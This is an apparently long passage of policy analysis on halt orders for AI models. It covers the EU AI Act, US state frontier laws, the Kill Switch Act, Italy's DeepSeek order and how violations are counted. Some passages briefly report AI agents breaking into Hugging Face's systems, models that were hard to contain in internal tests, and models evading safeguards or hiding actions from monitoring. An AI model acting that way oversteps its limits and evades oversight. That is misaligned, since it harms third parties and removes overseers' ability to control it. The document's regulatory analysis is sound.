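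A model used only inside a company can still affect outsiders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Anthropic likewise told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models had been difficult, or even impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. This casts doubt on how well developers can control a running model, but it is not evidence that a developer has tried to turn one off and failed. It also makes noticing problems early more important, and in this arrangement the developer may be the only one able to do so.

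The developer of an internal model is both manufacturer and operator, like a company test-flying its own prototype. But the use of an internal model can be hidden from outsiders, unlike a prototype's flight, so a closer comparison is the 2012 simulator test of the 737 MAX that Boeing did not report to the FAA.

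## Whom do AI laws bind when a model must be withdrawn?

The US government's order of June 2026 named only Anthropic, and the companies that hosted and used Claude Fable 5 cut it off without receiving orders themselves. AI laws also put most duties on the developer. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which lets regulators give orders to several kinds of company, including deployers. Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

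### Who counts as an "operator" in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act uses "operator" far more broadly than aviation law does. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that builds an AI system and sells it in the EU is therefore always an operator, whereas Boeing is an operator under part 39 only when it uses an aircraft itself.

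A provider is a company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. The Act treats a model and a system built on it as separate products, so one chatbot can have two providers. For example, when GitHub offers Claude in Copilot, Anthropic provides the model and GitHub provides the system. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

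According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the broad category lets the law set common rules for everyone in the chain, while each party's specific duties depend on its role and its control over the system. A regulator can therefore choose the party best placed to act in each case.

The Act also distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies to systems that deployers already have, which are returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. The difference hardly matters for a closed model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off new and existing customers together. With an open-weight model, withdrawal might mean deleting the official download, while a recall would have to deal with copies on other companies' machines. The Act defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve"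 those results, so a provider might satisfy it by asking users to delete their copies, even if many refuse.

### Orders about AI systems

Two of the Act's duties apply without an order from a regulator. Both concern high-risk systems, which include AI for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that performs a safety function in regulated products. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

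This resembles the division of work in aviation, where the manufacturer develops the correction and the operator stops flying. But the FAA uses an AD to tell every operator what it has concluded, while a deployer's duty under Article 26 depends on what that deployer has reason to believe. If one hospital finds a dangerous fault in a diagnostic system and suspends its use, another hospital that hasn't noticed the fault may keep using the system until someone warns it.

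Article 79 lets a regulator make the decision instead. In each EU country, market surveillance authorities check that products on sale are safe and lawful. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 79*, an authority that finds a risky AI system breaks the Act requires the "relevant operator" to take corrective action, which can include withdrawal or recall. The operator has at most 15 working days to do so. If it doesn't do enough, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system in its own country and notify the others. The European Commission's *Article 81* explains that if another country or the Commission objects, the Commission reviews the measure. If the measure is justified, every member state must restrict the system too.

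An authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, according to SpringLex's *Article 82*. This is the Act's closest equivalent to an AD, because the FAA also orders corrections to aircraft whose designs it has already approved. But an AD applies to everyone who operates the product, whereas these orders go to particular companies. If an authority orders only the provider to recall a system, the hospitals using it aren't bound by that order and depend on the provider to disable the system or tell them to stop.

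### When the AI Office takes over

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved some of these cases to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in its group, developed. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its exclusive authority covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

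Under this rule, the AI Office would normally supervise Anthropic's own Claude app, while a national authority would supervise Copilot when it runs on Claude. If a Copilot user switched to a model from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the AI Office would probably supervise that use. A dangerous behaviour that appeared in both the Claude app and Copilot might therefore require action from two regulators.

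The procedure could be slow. A national authority that suspects a violation in one of the AI Office's cases can ask the Office to investigate, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Before deciding that a company has broken the Act, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can see the file and offer commitments, which the Office can make binding instead of issuing an order. EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, although the authority can skip this step in an emergency. The FAA can also issue an emergency AD without prior comment, but it has long experience of this, while the AI Office's powers are only a few months old.

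The penalties for disobeying the AI Office can grow each day. Once it has ordered a correction or withdrawal, it can impose periodic payments of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover, as the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* interprets the rule. It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum amounts are:

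Single fine: 3% × €10 billion = €300 million

Daily payment: 5% × (€10 billion ÷ 365) ≈ €1.37 million

The daily payments would equal the fine after 219 days. They are a little like the FAA's separate violation for each flight, because the company pays more the longer it disobeys. But they are charged by the day, whatever the number of uses, so at the same turnover a company would pay the same whether its model answered a thousand requests a day or a billion.

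### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

Stopping one system may not be enough if the fault is in a model that thousands of systems share. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. Before making a request, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

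Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't carry out the requested measure, so the "request" is not voluntary. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 93 concerns only the provider. This may be enough for a closed model, as the suspension of Fable 5 suggests. But the provider of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded, and a national authority would need separate grounds under Article 79 to act against a company that kept using a copy.

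The power also seems not to cover most models that a developer uses only for its own research, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

### Which powers apply in December 2026

The 2026 amendment delayed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards and the bodies that assess such systems weren't ready. The amended timetable in *Article 113* gives two new dates, one for the listed uses and a later one for regulated products. The main powers now stand as follows:

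| Provision | Party bound | Requirement or power | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act | No; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Must suspend use if the system may present a risk | No; same dates |
| Article 79 | The relevant "operator" | National authority can order correction, withdrawal or recall | Yes |
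| Articles 75 to 75d | Mainly providers whose systems use their own models | AI Office can order the same and impose daily payments | Yes |
| Article 93 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes |

The EU's regulators already have powers to withdraw AI systems, but the deployer's own duty to suspend use won't apply for at least a year. The delay also narrows the regulators' powers, because an order under Article 79 requires a breach of the Act and a company can't yet breach the high-risk rules. For now, an authority would have to base an order on rules already in force, such as the bans on certain practices or the duties to tell people they are dealing with AI. Article 82 requires no breach, but it covers only high-risk systems and so probably has little use before December 2027.

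Since 2 December 2026, two new bans have prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the bans if it offers a system for either purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to make such material. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures. According to the regulation's preamble, these need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. The EU therefore expects less of a provider that has given up control of its product. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

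Even after 2027, many older systems may be exempt from the high-risk rules. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to companies' existing high-risk systems only if the systems' designs later change significantly, although the bans apply regardless. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Aviation law takes nearly the opposite approach, because the main purpose of an AD is to correct products already in service. Existing software may be expensive to bring up to a new standard, which is a fair reason not to apply every new requirement to it, but a weaker reason to exempt it from an order to fix a newly discovered danger.

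### Where the cloud host falls

The Act's six kinds of "operator" do not include cloud hosts as such, so a host's duties depend on what it sells or uses. A host that rents out machines and lets customers load their own models supplies computers rather than an AI system, and seems to fall outside all six. A host is a provider if it sells an AI system under its own name, and a deployer if it uses one in its own work.

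Companies that sell access to others' AI are harder to classify. A distributor is a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI system available in the EU. That could include a cloud host that offers another company's finished chatbot. But the definition mentions systems, not models, so a company that offers models for customers to build on, as Amazon does through Bedrock, could argue that it isn't a distributor.

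The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance gives authorities one way to act against some hosts that aren't "operators". They can order internet companies to restrict access to a website or app when a product poses a serious risk and no other effective means is available. They must first have ordered the removal of the relevant content, or a warning to users, and been refused. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office this power too. The Office could use it to block a dangerous public chatbot, but it is much less suited to a copy of a model that a company runs inside its own network, which has no public website or app to restrict.

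### The American state laws

California enacted the first US law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, with SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Illinois became the third state in July 2026 with SB 315 and went further by requiring annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

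All three laws bind developers. A model generally counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, and the strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York originally defined large developers by their spending on computing, but later amended its law to adopt California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Revenue is easier to check, but it is a poor measure of risk for open-weight models, because a developer might earn little from a very capable model that it gives away.

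These laws impose almost no duties on deployers. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate them as a separate class. A bank that saw a frontier model behave dangerously would have no duty under the act to report it or stop using it. Aviation law, by contrast, requires both airlines and manufacturers to report failures.

The state deadlines for reporting incidents are longer than the FAA's:

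| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA section 21.3 | Manufacturer or other approval holder | 24 hours after determining that a defect is reportable | $75,000 per violation |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
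| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | $3 million |

The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which describes the version before the latest amendment, New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A slow investigation therefore delays the report, as it does under section 21.3. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. A developer there could still dispute when it discovered an incident, but it would be harder to claim that months of investigation came before the discovery.

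The incidents that must be reported also differ from aviation's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that materialises, injury or major property damage caused by loss of control, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Only the category for evading safeguards resembles the FAA's rule that manufacturers must report defects that could cause an accident but have not yet caused one.

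Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, or Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank. But it also means deployers can't look up whether a model they rely on has had a serious incident, whereas ADs are public so that operators can find them.

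California and Illinois require large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms this duty for Illinois. The states therefore get information about some models that the public can't use and that the EU's definition seems to leave out, although the developers write the summaries.

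None of the three laws creates a procedure for the state to order a model withdrawn. The attorney general can sue for a penalty after a violation, but a dangerous model isn't in itself a violation. The nearest thing to a halt rule is California's penalty for large developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to suspend a model after a certain test result, the state could seek a penalty if the developer kept the model in use. But the developer decides what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

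New York comes closer to licensing. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a statement of its identity, contact details and, for some companies, ownership before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. A regulator would therefore know whom to call in an emergency. But the statements identify only developers, so they would not help the regulator find deployers running copies of an open-weight model.

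### California's vetoed shutdown rule

California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown." It would also have had to describe in its safety plan when it would use one, and to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

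A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a model and the operation of every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. The duty therefore did not cover copies of open-weight models that other people had downloaded. Without this limit, a developer could have broken the law simply because someone else refused to turn off a downloaded copy.

SB 1047 would have partly filled this gap by regulating the companies that run large computing clusters. Before selling a customer enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, these companies would have had to identify the customer and assess what it intended to do. They would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down the machines such a customer was using to train or run models. The later state laws place no such direct duty on cloud hosts. But running a finished model can take far fewer chips than training one,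 so many companies using downloaded models would have bought too little computing power to trigger these duties.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. That is a reasonable criticism of a law that leaves out deployers, who decide where a model is used. SB 53 did not fix this problem, because it also covers models by size. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, it also dropped the "kill switch" requirement.

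### Federal proposals

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the department restrict or prohibit particular foreign customers' accounts, which would have worked as a halt order to the cloud company. The department had not made the rule final when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement, and there is no sign of a final rule since.

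Even if the rule had been in force, it would have been of limited use for stopping a model. It concerned foreign customers, so it would not have covered an American company running a dangerous model on rented machines.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in September 2025, would come close to creating a power to halt AI systems. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Like the state laws, it applies to developers. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

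Days before Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, Trump also cancelled a plan to let the federal government vet frontier models in advance, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. When officials wanted to stop Fable 5 a few weeks later, they used export controls, which govern foreigners' access to technology, not all use of a model.

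### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's January 2025 order against DeepSeek shows what can happen when a regulator binds only a foreign developer. The Chinese company had just released R1, an open-weight model that became popular worldwide through a free chatbot. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it.

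On 30 January 2025, the Garante ordered Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy as soon as they received the order (Garante, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). It warned them that disobedience could bring fines and criminal penalties. The order placed no requirements on Apple, Google, internet providers or any company hosting DeepSeek's models.

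Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Italians could not get the app from Apple's or Google's app stores on 29 January, the day before the Garante's order. DeepSeek said it had removed the app itself, and Italy's competition authority later described the removal as voluntary. The case is therefore weak evidence that regulators can rely on app stores to enforce a halt order. The Garante's inquiry may still have prompted the removal.

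On the day of the order, the Garante found that existing users could still log in to DeepSeek's website, while a notice about cyberattacks warned new users that registration might be busy. The Garante nevertheless announced in its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), that it had blocked DeepSeek.

Nearly a year later, the website was still serving Italians. In December 2025 the competition authority, AGCM (2025), closed a separate investigation into whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek promised to show permanent warnings in Italian and to display Italian terms of use to visitors with Italian internet addresses. The Italian version would be the first national version of its website. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that a journalist who checked the site in January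 2026 found a longer warning already on the Italian version.

The Garante had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, while the AGCM was negotiating what warnings it should give them. A chatbot can hardly answer people without processing some of their data, so unless the Garante had lifted its order, DeepSeek was apparently disobeying it. The Garante had little leverage because, according to the AGCM, DeepSeek has no offices outside China and offers its services for free, which leaves few assets or payments in Italy to seize. DeepSeek did cooperate with the AGCM, which could have fined it up to €10 million but asked for warnings rather than a shutdown.

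The order also didn't require DeepSeek to take down the model's weights, or Italian companies to stop using copies they had already downloaded. Romano explains in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* that the order was based on data protection law because the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models did not yet apply. An Italian company that ran R1 on its own computers would send no customer data to DeepSeek, so the Garante's main concerns about DeepSeek's service would not arise.

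## Should an AI halt order bind developers, cloud hosts or deployers?

A halt order should probably bind developers, cloud hosts and deployers, with different duties for each. Its central rule, taken from aviation, could be that whoever runs a copy of the model must stop it, even if another company caused the fault and nobody has a repair yet. A closed model is run by the developer or the cloud host that serves it. A downloaded open-weight model is run by the deployer, along with the host if the deployer rents its machines. This approach is inferred from how airworthiness directives work, and it goes further than most published proposals, which mainly bind developers.

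### Binding the developer

A few developers can stop closed models almost everywhere. In June 2026, one order to Anthropic cut off Fable 5 for customers of AWS, Microsoft's Azure Foundry and GitHub Copilot, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). The developer is also usually best able to repair the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, argues that changing the model prevents prohibited content more reliably than making every company that builds on it add overlapping safeguards.

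Politicians of both parties favour this approach. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would require the companies it covers to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend one account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do any of these. Brad Carson, who heads an advocacy group, told Nextgov (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026) that developers should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch". In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and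 Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

Anthropic also accepts that governments need such a power, but wants a high threshold for using it. Under a draft bill it circulated in October, a judge in Washington could prohibit a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). None of these proposals had become law when Bureau of AI published *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* on 23 November.

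Lieu's office describes the Kill Switch Act as a duty on "developers of the most powerful AI systems" (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but the bill's wording doesn't quite match that description. It would cover a company that operates a model costing more than $100 million in computing power, or a system containing one, and offers the model to others through a hosted service or similar means. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. A large cloud host could therefore qualify, while a developer that only publishes weights seems exempt because it offers no service. A developer that keeps its best model for its own staff and a start-up selling its first product also seem exempt. The Secretary could revise these definitions each year, and would have to consider how companies make their weights available.

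The main objection to binding only developers is that they cannot recall downloaded weights. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado (2026) argues that a power to switch off models works fully only for closed models that a company hosts. She therefore proposes evaluating open-weight models before their developers release them.

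She is right about the copies, but regulators often find a fault only after a product is in use, which is why ADs exist. The developer of an open-weight model can still take down the official download, warn users and publish a corrected version. Those duties resemble an aircraft manufacturer's, and in both cases regulators also need to issue a separate order to the companies running the product.

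### Binding the cloud host

A host can act when the developer refuses, is abroad, no longer exists or has not yet been identified. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, a regulator would not have known which developer to order to stop. Hugging Face was the victim, not the agents' host, but the case shows that companies whose systems agents use can sometimes respond before the developer does.

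Agents also make hosts more important because one task may depend on several companies' machines. The agent's program may run on one server and the model on another. If the developer stops the model from answering, the program keeps running and may carry out instructions it has already received. If a host shuts down the program's server, someone can restart the program elsewhere.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. He found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None covered the servers agents run on, their chips or the power supply. He proposes letting an agency order compute providers, the gateways that carry agents' requests, and model-hosting services to interrupt specified activity when it threatens serious, imminent harm.

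The objection to binding cloud hosts is that a host often cannot tell which model a customer is running, and cutting off the whole account would stop lawful work. Perez responds by proposing narrow orders. Each would identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still necessary. Affected companies could seek prompt review.

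That protects other customers, but it weakens the power against anyone who hides what they are running. One compromise, inferred here and not part of Perez's proposal, is for the host to remove the model from its own catalogue, suspend workloads that the regulator has identified, and send the order to all other customers that might be running the model. The host would suspend a whole account only if the regulator had good evidence that the customer was using the model and the customer refused to stop.

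### Binding the deployer

The deployer knows what would happen if the model stopped. A hospital, for example, knows which patients are waiting for a result and whether staff can do the work by hand. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that users best understand how they will use a system, and so what is at risk if it fails. A deployer that runs the model on its own computers may also be the only party able to turn off that copy.

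South Korea's law already allows halt orders against users as well as developers and providers. According to Perez, the head of any central government agency can require them to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and the law doesn't settle which agency acts or which party carries out the shutdown.

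The case against binding deployers is that there may be thousands of them, and most know little about the model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", meaning that companies can see little beyond their direct contractual partners. Perez adds that deployers depend on developers more than airlines depend on manufacturers. An airline has its own engineers and flight data, so it can challenge what the manufacturer tells it. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer says many companies using a product with ChatGPT built in could not add the shutdown functions the bill requires.

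These are good reasons not to make deployers diagnose or repair a model, but they can stop using it without doing either. A halt order, like an airworthiness directive, would specify which model to stop using and by when.

Even so, a deployer must know where it uses the model. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*) suggested that clients identify the internal tools, sales platforms and other systems that called the model. A small business may have no one who can do this. A sensible rule might require every deployer to stop using the model, but require only large companies and those in fields such as medicine to report that they have.

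### A layered order

The arguments above suggest the following division of duties:

| Party | Immediate duty | Later duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop serving the dangerous model or use, stop distributing it, and warn hosts and deployers | Develop a fix and give the regulator evidence that it works |
| Cloud host | Remove the model from its own catalogue and suspend identified workloads | Forward the order to other customers that may run the model, and report what it stopped |
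| Deployer | Stop using the model and cancel tasks it has already started | Certify that use has stopped, with records to support this |

California already has a small version of this arrangement, though it concerns labelling rather than danger. Perez describes a rule, in force since August 2026, for companies that license generative AI systems to others. If a company learns that a customer has altered its system so that it can no longer label content as AI-made, the company must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours. The customer has its own duty to stop using the system, so the rule doesn't rely on one company to enforce the law against the other.

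Voluntary cooperation would be less dependable. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. In a review that Perez quotes, one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez would therefore require that, before an AI system is deployed, a plan bind every company whose help might be needed to halt it.

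The plan should also cover how companies verify an order, because anyone who could forge one could shut down a hospital's systems or a competitor's product. Perez argues that both the verification and the means of stopping must work independently of the agent, which should have no part in deciding whether an order applies to it.

#### Which duty survives

Each party's duty to stop running the model should hold even if the others fail to act. The host must remove the model from its service even if the developer ignores the order, and the deployer must stop using it even if the host does nothing. If the developer goes bankrupt, there may never be a fix, and the model should stay off unless the regulator approves another remedy, as an aircraft would stay grounded under part 39.

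To work, a halt order must bind the company that controls the model, whatever its legal role. Perez identifies a problem in the EU's AI Act. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, replaces the original company as the system's provider. The duty to correct the system can therefore pass to a company less able to stop it, because the original company may still run the underlying model.

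#### Who should pay

The Kill Switch Act has no rule on who pays for lost service. Under one reasonable division, inferred from aviation, the developer would pay for the fix and refund customers for access they cannot use. Deployers would bear the cost of interrupted work unless their contracts provide otherwise. If developers had to compensate every user for all lost business, they would have a strong reason to conceal faults. Bearing some of the loss would also encourage deployers to keep a backup.

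This is less fair to a deployer that has no realistic substitute, or one that got an open-weight model for free and has no contract to enforce against the developer. Hosts should bear their own small administrative costs but have legal protection when they obey an order in good faith. If the government issues an order without adequate evidence, the case for making it pay compensation is stronger than the case for making any of the companies pay.

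#### When to use it

A mistaken halt could do serious harm. Maldonado points out that British hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the order hurt people defending computer systems. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that all software has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government will switch off a model whenever someone finds a flaw in it.

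Regulators can meet much of this objection by ordering less than a full shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the lack of proportionate remedies. Maldonado would first give the developer a fixed time to patch the flaw, or restrict only the dangerous behaviour. She would allow a full halt only if these measures failed or there was a credible risk of catastrophe.

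She would also require evidence that the dangerous ability wasn't already available in open-weight or foreign models. That requirement might have prevented the Fable 5 order. According to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), every model that Anthropic tested with the government and Amazon could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. But the requirement is less suitable for a fault in a model's own behaviour, because a company whose agent deletes customers' files can't excuse it by showing that another company's agent does the same.

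Under the Kill Switch Act, the government could issue an order only after a listed incident had occurred, whereas an AD requires no such incident. Listed incidents include at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct, and a model hiding its actions from monitoring. Someone finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have qualified.

### What enforcement would need

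An AI regulator would need its own versions of the FAA's tools for enforcing ADs. The proposals in the middle column are inferences from aviation unless the text below attributes them to a source.

| Aviation tool | Possible AI counterpart | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Register of aircraft | Register of developers, hosts and large deployers, with the models they run and an emergency contact | Partial lists of developers or high-risk systems |
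| A flight | Each day that a company keeps a forbidden product in use | Daily penalties in EU law and in the Kill Switch Act |
| Maintenance records | Logs of model versions, where they run, and when someone turned them off | Company logs, with no common standard for halts |
| FAA inspectors | Technical staff with access to companies' systems and premises | Limited audit rules and voluntary outside evaluators |
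| Airline certificate | Permission to offer the most capable models or run very large computing clusters | No general AI licence in the United States |

No one could maintain a register of every copy of a model, because anyone can duplicate a file in minutes. Registering companies is more practical. New York's law provides for a published list of large frontier developers, and the EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Perez describes a national portal in Vietnam that receives incident reports and publishes information about AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes going further by recording which company controls each layer of a system, from the computers to the records of its conduct. This would help a regulator decide where to send an order, but it would miss people who never registered.

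The Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data showing how it operated. The company would also have to notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The government would then have to verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review, which would avoid the FAA's mistake of taking Southwest's word. But the bill doesn't require the company to show that outside deployers have stopped using copies.

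Inspectors would need enough technical knowledge to test a company's claims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to Perez. Voluntary access is useful, but a regulator needs access that a company cannot withdraw during a dispute. For models that never leave a company, the policy researcher Helen Toner suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

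A licence is the hardest tool to copy. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI created only a voluntary framework for government access to models before release, and stated that the relevant section authorised no mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the Fable 5 order nevertheless created a system in which companies need the government's permission. But an informal system lacks the published conditions and appeals that come with an airline's certificate.

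Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers free expression. Licensing AI companies would increase that danger if officials could revoke licences for political reasons. Revoking a licence would also stop a company's safe products, just as suspending an airline's certificate grounds its safe aircraft. A regulator could reserve revocation for repeated defiance and use orders and fines for everything else.

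Perez cites proposals by some researchers to build a form of licence into chips, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed it. Refusing renewal would stop a deployer's own machines without an inspector visiting them. But this would require replacing or modifying hardware already in use, and it could stop every job on the chip, including lawful ones.

### How to count violations

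The choice of what to count can matter more than the maximum fine. Suppose a law allows $75,000 per violation, and a deployer keeps using a forbidden model for ten days, during which it makes one million requests. If each day is a violation, the maximum is:

10 days × $75,000 = $750,000

If each request is a violation, it is:

1,000,000 requests × $75,000 = $75 billion

The second maximum is 100,000 times the first for the same conduct. It would bankrupt almost any company, so the regulator would have to ask for a tiny fraction of it, and the size of the fine would depend far more on the regulator's discretion than on the legal limit. At $3 a request, about the rate the FAA sought for most of Southwest's flights, the fine would be $3 million.

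A request is also a poor equivalent of a flight. People plan each flight and put passengers on board, while software can send a request in a fraction of a second. One company's agent may need 200 requests to finish a job that another company's agent finishes in two. Counting requests would make the first company's maximum penalty 100 times larger, even if both agents were equally dangerous.

Counting days avoids this, but it doesn't account for scale. A large company that earned $5 million a day from the model would hardly notice $75,000. The Kill Switch Act deals with this by allowing fines of up to $20 million for each day a company violates the emergency-order rules, or $200 million over ten days. The officials setting the fine would have to consider how serious the violation was and whether the company had tried in good faith to comply.

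It might be better to count one violation per product per day, though this is an inference. A company that kept the model in four products for ten days would commit 40 violations and, at up to $75,000 each, face a maximum penalty of $3 million. The law would need a higher limit for large companies, and the number of requests could help set the penalty within that limit. Companies might try to describe several products as one, so the order should list each product where possible.

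### An example with a closed model

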